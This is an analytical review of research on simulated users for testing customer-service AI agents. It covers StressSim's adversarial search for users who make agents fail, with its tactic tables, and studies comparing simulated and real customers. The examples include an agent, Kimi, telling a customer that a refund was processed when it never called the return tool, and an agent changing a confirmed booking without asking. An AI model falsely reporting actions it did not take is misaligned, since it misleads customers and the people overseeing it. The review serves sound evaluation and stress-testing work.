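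A customer with one request makes one attempt, so pass@1 is closer to what customers experience. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) also treat it as a central measure of practical performance, though they note that an average doesn't show how consistently an agent solves each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass^k as a pessimistic bound on what a model can do. The drops in StressSim are still worrying when measured by pass@1, particularly Kimi's fall from 55% to 27% on the shop tasks, but they are much smaller than a 70% loss.

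Gemini's MultiWOZ scores in the table don't quite fit five runs of each of 50 tasks. With that many runs, a pass^4 of 0.916 is possible only if Gemini solved 45 tasks in all five runs and four others in exactly four. Its pass@1 would then be at least 0.964, but the table gives 0.940. Perhaps some tasks had fewer than five valid conversations even after 15 retries. The discrepancy is small, but it makes the drop from 0.916 to 0.620 approximate.

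The number of tasks also limits the precision. With 50 tasks, a pass^4 of about 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.06. More runs of the same tasks would help only a little in predicting performance on other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks and found a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as independent would have greatly understated the error, at 0.025. Given this uncertainty, the drops of about 0.2 for Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol on the shop tasks are probably real, while Kimi's drop of 0.13 on the airline tasks could more easily be chance.

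The search itself adds more noise. Sharma and colleagues reran it on MultiWOZ with Kimi and different values of the penalty β. With β at 10, pass^4 was 0.420, and with β at 2 it was 0.340. This difference more likely reflects variation between searches than the expected trade-off between damage and validity, which is their explanation. The search scores each version of the instructions on a single conversation, and any β above 1 already puts every invalid conversation below every valid one, so both penalties should lead it to keep the same versions.

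### What the optimised users do

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-5.5 extract the tactics from the final instructions, grouped similar ones and counted how often each group appeared.

| Tactic | MultiWOZ | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back a detail or a later goal until a certain stage | 48% | 34% |
| Refer to earlier turns instead of repeating a value | 50% | 0% |
| Ask for an option by rank or comparison | 36% | 0% |
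| Test whether the agent confuses "available" with "booked", or mixes up identifiers | 24% | 8% |
| Combine several items or actions | 0% | 18% |
| Change or withhold consent just before the agent acts | 6% | 14% |
| Ask for actions in an order that blocks a later one | 0% | 8% |
| Use fragments or noisy wording | 10% | 0% |

For example, a user who refers to earlier turns might ask for train tickets for "the same group as lunch" instead of saying "six people". Noisy wording, which causes many errors in older trackers, was among the rarest tactics. Most of the others require the agent to keep track of what the user has decided and what the agent has actually done. However, the counts only cover the tactics the planner was instructed to use, and don't show which tactic caused a failure.

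The paper prints three failed conversations. In one, a customer wants to return a kettle and a keyboard but keep a pet bed. Kimi tells her that the return is in the system, with a refund of $384.62, and repeats this for several turns while she asks about the shipping label. Kimi had only looked up her account and orders, and never called the tool that makes a return. In another, GPT-5.4-nano confirms that it will exchange a broken office chair for a black leather one, then submits an exchange of the broken chair for itself. The agent is clearly at fault in both conversations.

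The third is more doubtful. The user has booked a table for six on Sunday and now needs a train on Monday, but asks only, "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?" GPT-5.4-nano moves the restaurant booking to Monday at 17:00 and announces the change. It should have asked before changing a confirmed booking. But a competent clerk couldn't have known that the question was about a train, and a real customer would surely have objected when told that lunch had moved to Monday evening. This user goes on to ask about the train and never mentions the restaurant again, so the mistake stays in the database and the task fails.

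### Tactics tuned to one agent

To see whether the tactics work more widely, Sharma and colleagues used instructions optimised against one agent to test another on the shop tasks. These are the pass^4 scores:

| Instructions optimised against | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| no agent (standard user) | 0.320 | 0.296 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.184 | 0.264 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.100 | 0.304 |
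| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 0.112 |

Instructions tuned to GPT-5.4-nano did over half as much damage to Gemini as instructions tuned to Gemini itself. Neither set had a clear effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a search aimed at GPT-5.6 Sol found instructions that cut its score by 62%. A company therefore can't assume its agent is safe just because the agent handles conversations that defeated another model. PromptAttack's wordings transferred much better between trackers, perhaps partly because many of them changed the request itself.

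The transfer test also helps show whether StressSim's three modules alone make the user harder to serve, for instance because the writer can't see the conversation. The main experiment can't show this, because the standard user lacks the modules and Sharma and colleagues don't report a run with the modules and ordinary instructions. The modules alone seem unlikely to make the user harder for GPT-5.6 Sol, since its score barely changed with users that had the same modules and borrowed instructions. For Gemini, the modules may account for part of the drop.

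### The hand-written user that did more damage

Sharma and colleagues also ran four hand-written users based on those of Shim and colleagues. On MultiWOZ, the user who asks for unavailable services lowered the performance of all three agents more than StressSim did. Initial goal alignment is the share of conversations that were valid on the first attempt.

| Agent on MultiWOZ | User | pass@1 | pass^4 | Initial goal alignment |
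|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | unavailable service | 0.416 | 0.044 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | StressSim | 0.636 | 0.168 | 0.96 |
| Kimi K2.6 | unavailable service | 0.604 | 0.208 | 0.84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | StressSim | 0.784 | 0.384 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | unavailable service | 0.652 | 0.160 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | StressSim | 0.856 | 0.620 | 1.00 |

The paper acknowledges the lower scores but says they come with clearly worse goal preservation, citing the alignment figures of 0.80 and 0.84. It doesn't mention Gemini's alignment of 0.98, where goal preservation barely suffered and the gap in pass^4 was the largest. The explanation is weak even for the other two agents, because the scores include only valid conversations. A user who often produces invalid conversations requires more retries, but the invalid attempts don't lower the agent's score.

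The result is also odd compared with Shim and colleagues' own. Their user with impossible wishes lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score on MultiWOZ by only about three points, while the new version lowered Gemini's from 94% to 65%. The two experiments differ in their tasks, their agents and the model that plays the user. GPT-5.4-nano, playing the user, may have turned down bookings that couldn't include the extra wishes, leaving the agent with nothing to book. Sharma and colleagues print no conversations with this user, so the cause remains unclear.

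On τ-bench, no hand-written user produced a lower pass^4 than StressSim, but in six of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, at least one of the four lowered pass@1 more than StressSim did. Some of these differences are tiny, and picking the harshest of four users is itself a small search. Still, a few simple scripts often matched or nearly matched a search that uses 20 conversations per task, and sometimes beat it. A tester with a limited budget should probably try the scripts first.

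### Did the user still want the same thing?

A search that rewards failure will exploit any weakness in the definition of a valid user, so the results depend heavily on the judge. Two people checked the judge's verdicts on 100 conversations, about half of which it had accepted. One agreed with its overall verdict in 84 cases and the other in 92, and they agreed with each other about as often.

The judge's most important errors are the invalid conversations it accepted. The published agreement rates imply that it accepted 51 of the 100 conversations, and that one annotator would have rejected five of those (10%) and the other three (6%). In the worst case, each of these invalid conversations failed only because of the user, and the standard user never caused such failures. Invalid conversations could then account for up to ten points of a drop in pass@1. That could explain all of Gemini's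 eight-point loss on MultiWOZ, but not all of the 20 and 28 points that Gemini and Kimi lost on the shop tasks.

The judge was stricter than the annotators about missing information. It flagged 13 conversations for this, but one annotator agreed on only three of them and the other on only eight. Sharma and colleagues rightly call this the safer kind of error, since it removes usable conversations instead of letting bad ones in.

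But the check may have a larger gap, because neither judge compares what the user asks for with what the goal contains. One judge compares the user's messages with a list of required details. The other decides whether the user behaves naturally and pursues the goal, but its printed instructions include the conversation and not the goal. An extra demand could therefore pass unnoticed, for example when the user asks for an option by rank. If the goal is any train after 16:45, a user who insists on the last train of the day has changed the task. The gap may also explain why the user with impossible wishes could score 0.98 for goal alignment. The annotators used the same rubric as the judge, so their agreement is little evidence that the check catches extra demands.

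Keeping a simulated user on task is hard even without a search for failures. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) aims for varied user replies instead. Its program returns to a turning point in a τ-bench conversation, generates three alternative user replies and continues with the one least like the original. On the airline tasks, a language model judged that 25% of these replies missed the user's purpose, compared with 28% of the standard simulator's messages. With 12 conversations per task, the method raised the average number of tasks per domain with at least one failure only from 78 to 81.

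### From the worst user to ordinary customers

Scores were lower than expected even with the cooperative user. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 48% of the shop tasks, whereas GPT-4o solved 61% of the full set of 115 in 2024. A newer and much stronger model is unlikely to be worse at these tasks, so something in the setup probably held it back.

One possible explanation is the choice of GPT-5.4-nano to play the user. Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on a later version of the shop tasks in *UserProxyBench* and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%, and was lowest with GPT-5.4-mini, a model from the same family as GPT-5.4-nano. Jain and Sandhu also found that simulated users' most common fault is volunteering information before the agent asks, although their instructions in τ-bench are to wait. StressSim's most frequent tactic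 on τ-bench, holding details back, is therefore partly what τ-bench customers are supposed to do anyway.

All the models also ran with low reasoning effort, which limits how much a model thinks before it acts. Sharma and colleagues list this as a limitation. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that agents on programming tasks check their own work more at higher effort. More checking might have caught the return that Kimi never made. But higher effort doesn't reliably help. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from its high setting to the next one up on a set of command-line tasks, it newly solved five tasks but failed eight that it had solved before.

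The search produces separate instructions for every task and every agent, so the StressSim scores describe a shop where each customer uses the tactic that the agent handles worst for that request. If only one customer in ten behaved this way and the rest behaved like the standard user, Gemini's success rate on the shop tasks would fall from 58.8% to about 56.8%. Nobody knows the real proportion, but it would have to be very high for the average success rate to fall by nearly as much as the table shows.

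A longer search can find even harder users. When Sharma and colleagues doubled the search on the shop tasks to 40 conversations, Gemini's pass^4 stayed at 0.100 but its pass@4 fell from 0.668 to 0.568, which means it failed more consistently on some tasks. On MultiWOZ, all three agents had a pass@4 of 0.98 against StressSim, so they could complete nearly every booking with these users, though not on every attempt.

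Like other adversarial searches, StressSim is better for finding faults than for estimating how often they occur. A developer who reads that Kimi confirmed a return it never made can add a check that the tool call took place, even if few customers would trigger the error. Estimating the failure rate in ordinary use requires a different kind of search. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) also evolves its simulated users over many rounds, but it rewards them for being varied and resembling people, not for making the agent fail.

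## Whether simulated users predict results with real people

When a language model plays the customer, whether an agent's score predicts how it would do with real customers depends on what the score is for. A developer looking for faults needs simulated users who talk like people, because users who talk differently will trigger different faults. A company deciding whether an agent is good enough to launch needs a success rate close to the one real customers would produce. A company choosing between two agents only needs the better one to score higher, even if both scores are too high.

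A simulator can be reliable for one of these purposes and not for another. If it overstates every agent's success rate by ten points, it still ranks the agents correctly. But the ranking can also be wrong if it overstates some agents' rates more than others. This is a realistic worry, since digressing users lowered the performance of Qwen3-235B far more than that of GPT-4.1-mini.

### The same tasks with 451 people

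The largest direct comparison is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, from March 2026. In it, 451 people played the customers in all 165 retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, typing to an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. Each task had three conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

The models didn't write like the people. About 29% of the people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49% of its messages, while the people did so in 15% of theirs. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added, before the agent asked again, that it couldn't remember the order number.

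The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models as simulated users, up to 77.8%. The human figure has a margin of error of about four points, so chance doesn't explain the gap between it and the highest simulated rate, though that rate is the extreme case among 31 simulators.

To compare success rates more closely, the researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gaps:

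$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|s_b^{\text{sim}} - s_b^{\text{human}}\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total, and the two s terms are the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. By this measure, GPT-4o differed from people by 9.6 points, the smallest gap among the 16 simulators in the main results. Different groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points, so GPT-4o matched people's results almost as closely as a second group of people would. Yet it had one of the lowest scores for human-like communication style. Qwen3-235B had the highest style score but a larger gap, 11.7 points. Apparently a simulator doesn't have to write like a person to produce roughly the right success rate, at least for this agent.

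Telling a simulator to act more like a person didn't help either. On 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. Its politeness moved closer to the human level, but the average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

The human success rate may be a little higher than it would be with real customers, some of whom are careless. The participants were playing a role, and the researchers used a language model to discard conversations in which they played it badly.

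*Lost in Simulation* tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 of the shop tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With Americans, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, and its success rate differed from the rate with simulated users by an average of 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. The paper concludes that simulation underestimates agents on hard tasks and overestimates them on moderate ones.

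Part of this pattern probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, and used the same runs as the simulated score. An agent with a true success rate of 31% on a task would fail all five runs about 16% of the time. On tasks chosen because the agent failed every run, it would therefore tend to do better on a second try, even with the same simulated user.

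The overall average is less affected. The researchers took three tasks from each of six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average is 50%. The agent averaged 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, it averaged 52.1% with Standard American English speakers and 33.4% with African American Vernacular English speakers, although the latter group had only 22 people. An overall average would hide the fact that the simulation was about right for one group and too optimistic for the other.

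### A model trained to write like users

Most simulators are assistant models instructed to act as a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model, UserLM-8b, to predict the user's messages in 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. An AI-text detector gave UserLM-8b's opening messages an average 80% likelihood of being human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

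Naous and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 65 mathematics and programming tasks with simulated users. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They regard the lower score as the more realistic estimate, but no people did these tasks, so the experiment can't show which score is closer to what GPT-4o would achieve with real users.

UserLM-8b also changed some of the tasks by adding demands that weren't in the original, at a rate of 43.8% compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. One was to avoid Python's built-in minimum and maximum functions. Real users do make such demands, but the demands can make a task harder, and StressSim's validity judge might also have accepted them. UserLM-8b conveyed less of the necessary information, about 76% compared with 85%.

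UserLM-8b was a poor substitute for real users on τ-bench, where the two have been compared. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports that it gave nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, which the researchers attribute to UserLM-8b's trouble following its instructions. A lower agent score is therefore not evidence that a simulated user is more realistic.

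### Ranking nine assistants

Neither τ-bench study can test rankings, because in each one people talked to only one agent. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. The people wanted help with a mathematics problem or with writing a document, and afterwards rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations, which it also rated.

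The comparison covers 27 groups per task, each combining one assistant with one difficulty level or document type. It uses Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. A simulator with basic instructions reached 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of each person, including how long their messages were and how they gave feedback, raised these scores to 0.77 and 0.70.

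These are good results, particularly since the rater, GPT-4o, limits how high they can go. Its ratings of the real conversations correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents.

However, each profile came from the conversation the simulator was supposed to reproduce, so it may reflect how the assistant behaved in that conversation. The result for documents also depends heavily on the two Phi-3 models, which account for six of the 27 groups. People rated these two lower than the other assistants, which all received similar ratings. If the simulator and the people both ranked those six groups last and otherwise agreed only by chance, ρ would be about 0.52. The 0.70 is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the simulator can tell good assistants apart.

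### Satisfying conversations in which the task failed

Many companies choose between versions of an agent by letting simulated users talk to each one and having a language model score the transcripts. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested whether a high score means the agent completed the task. The simulated customers had different personas, such as impatient or skeptical, and brought tasks from τ²-bench, whose automatic check determined whether the agent had succeeded.

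The ratings came from people and language models rather than from the simulated customers. Three people who didn't know the outcomes rated 150 transcripts from 1 to 7. Language models rated a larger set in two roles, as a "shopper" who saw neither the task nor the tool calls and as a "supervisor" who saw both and judged whether the agent had followed the policy and solved the problem.

| Rater | Failed, among conversations rated satisfactory | Failed, among all conversations |
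|---|---|---|
| Three people | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Language model as shopper | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Language model as supervisor | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The people's approval did not indicate whether the agent had succeeded. Their 57.5% comes from 23 of 40 conversations, so the true rate could be from about 42% to 73%. The sample also included agents that the researchers had deliberately impaired. One of these, cut off after six steps, never completed a task, yet its average rating of 4.6 was about as high as the best-rated working version's. A polite conversation that stops halfway can evidently read well, though a real customer who never received a refund might rate it lower.

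To check whether one simulator had caused the mismatch, Bodhwani and colleagues replaced the simulated customer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5.4, a model from a different provider. They kept the same agents, tasks and raters, and used 216 conversations for each simulator.

| Simulated customer | Mean verified score | Failed, all | Failed, shopper satisfied | Failed, supervisor satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
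| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.32 | 68% | 52.9% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 79% | 69.8% | 66.7% |

With both simulators, a large share of the conversations rated satisfactory had failed, so the mismatch isn't specific to one simulator. But in all four cases these conversations failed less often than average, so the ratings were somewhat informative here. The paper compares their failure rates with a target of 20%, which makes the ratings look less informative than they were.

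The drop in the verified score matters more for predicting a success rate. The same agents on the same tasks scored a third lower, 0.21 instead of 0.32, because a different model played the customer. The experiment doesn't show which score is closer to what the agents would get with real people.

Rankings were steadier. Across 25 agent configurations, the supervisor's ranking correlated with the verified one at 0.94 when Claude played the customer and 0.93 when GPT-5.4 did. However, when two agents' verified scores were less than 0.1 apart, the supervisor ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for pairs further apart. Both rankings come from the same simulated conversations, so comparing them tests the supervisor's scoring, not whether real customers would produce the same order.

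People can also be satisfied with a conversation that failed. Among the SimulatorArena tutoring conversations that Bodhwani and colleagues examined, participants rated 31 at 8 or higher, and 12 of those ended with a wrong answer. On τ-bench, people thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check. Some probably couldn't see an error in the database. In other cases the check may have been wrong, since τ-bench has known faults. "Success with real people" can therefore mean that the user was satisfied or that the database was correct, and a simulator that predicts one may not predict the other.

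### A simulator trained on a chatbot's own users

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) make the best case for simulation in *DIAL*. Most of them work at Slingshot AI, which runs the mental-health chatbot Ash, so they could train a simulator on data from Ash's users and compare the results with real use.

They first fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 160,000 user sessions. They then trained a second model, the discriminator, to estimate after each user message the probability p_t that the session was real. Each simulated message gets the score

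$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

which is negative if the message made the session look more artificial. For the lowest-scoring messages, the simulator writes eight alternatives, and training teaches it to prefer the most realistic one. The researchers repeated this three times, with a new discriminator each time. Before these rounds, members of their team could pick the real session out of a pair 67% of the time. Afterwards they managed 55%, where guessing gives 50%.

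The predicted outcome was the issue rate, the share of the chatbot's messages with a problem such as a lack of empathy. Across 14 versions of the chatbot, issue rates with simulated users and with real users correlated at 0.53 before the extra rounds and 0.82 after the second. The correlation was 0.48 when GPT-4o was instructed to play the user.

With only 14 versions, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.82 correlation runs from about 0.51 to 0.94. GPT-5 identified the issues in both the simulated and the real sessions, and a human reviewer agreed with only 45% of the ones it flagged. If GPT-5 tended to flag a particular version because of its style, it would do so in both settings, which would raise the correlation.

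Zhu and colleagues also repeated a live experiment using the simulator as it was before the extra rounds. The company had retrained three chatbots to reduce issues, but the simulator predicted that issues would increase in all three. With real users, the issue rate rose from 2.71% to 3.56% in one chatbot and from 2.32% to 2.64% in another, but fell from 1.54% to 1.42% in the third. Only the first change was statistically significant. The paper incorrectly describes the directions as consistent for all three chatbots. The simulation still correctly indicated that the retraining hadn't worked as intended.

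None of this measures whether an agent completes a task. The researchers also applied the method to MultiWOZ, where the measured success rate fell from 98.3% to 93.0% over the three rounds. That measure doesn't check the system's answers against the database, and no real users took part.

### Evidence from deployed agents

Very little published work compares a customer-service agent's test scores with what happened after launch. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, come closest. They built five agents that help customers of the bank Nubank with matters such as card delivery and debt. Language models score each new version on real or simulated conversations. Versions that score well enough go to an A/B test, in which some customers get the new version and others get the old one.

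The card-delivery agent scored 37 points higher than earlier versions on a survey asking customers whether they would recommend the service, and the share of requests it resolved without a human agent was 29 points higher. Gupta and colleagues report that scores in simulation correlated strongly with these customer results.

This is evidence that simulation can guide development, but it has gaps. Versions that scored badly never reached customers, so nobody knows whether the tests rejected any good ones. Customers answer the survey immediately after the conversation, before they can know whether the new card will arrive. The paper also notes that a company can raise satisfaction by passing difficult cases to human staff. That can't explain the card-delivery result, though, because the agent also handled more requests by itself.

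In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, Luo and Gao (2026) describe similar tests at Meta. Their simulated customer must express everything the original customer wanted and add nothing. Even so, they don't assume it is equivalent to a real user, and don't compare simulated scores with customer outcomes.

Their audits show that the judge can fail even when the users are real. A set of language-model judges had been in use for over a year before anyone checked its verdicts on live conversations against independently reviewed labels. Its rate of correctly detected agent failures minus its rate of false alarms was −0.022, no better than chance. Repeated revisions raised this to 0.550. If the judge's error rates stay the same from one agent to the next, then

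$$\text{measured difference} = (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}) \times \text{true difference}$$

where TPR is the rate of correct detections and FPR the rate of false alarms. At 0.55, a true improvement of ten points shows up as 5.5.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. This should catch large errors at a reasonable cost, but it won't show which of two closely matched agents is better. With 495 human conversations per agent, as in that study, the difference between two agents that both succeed about 64% of the time has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. At the $5 to $6.50 per conversation that Dou and colleagues paid, 495 conversations would cost about $3,000 per agent.
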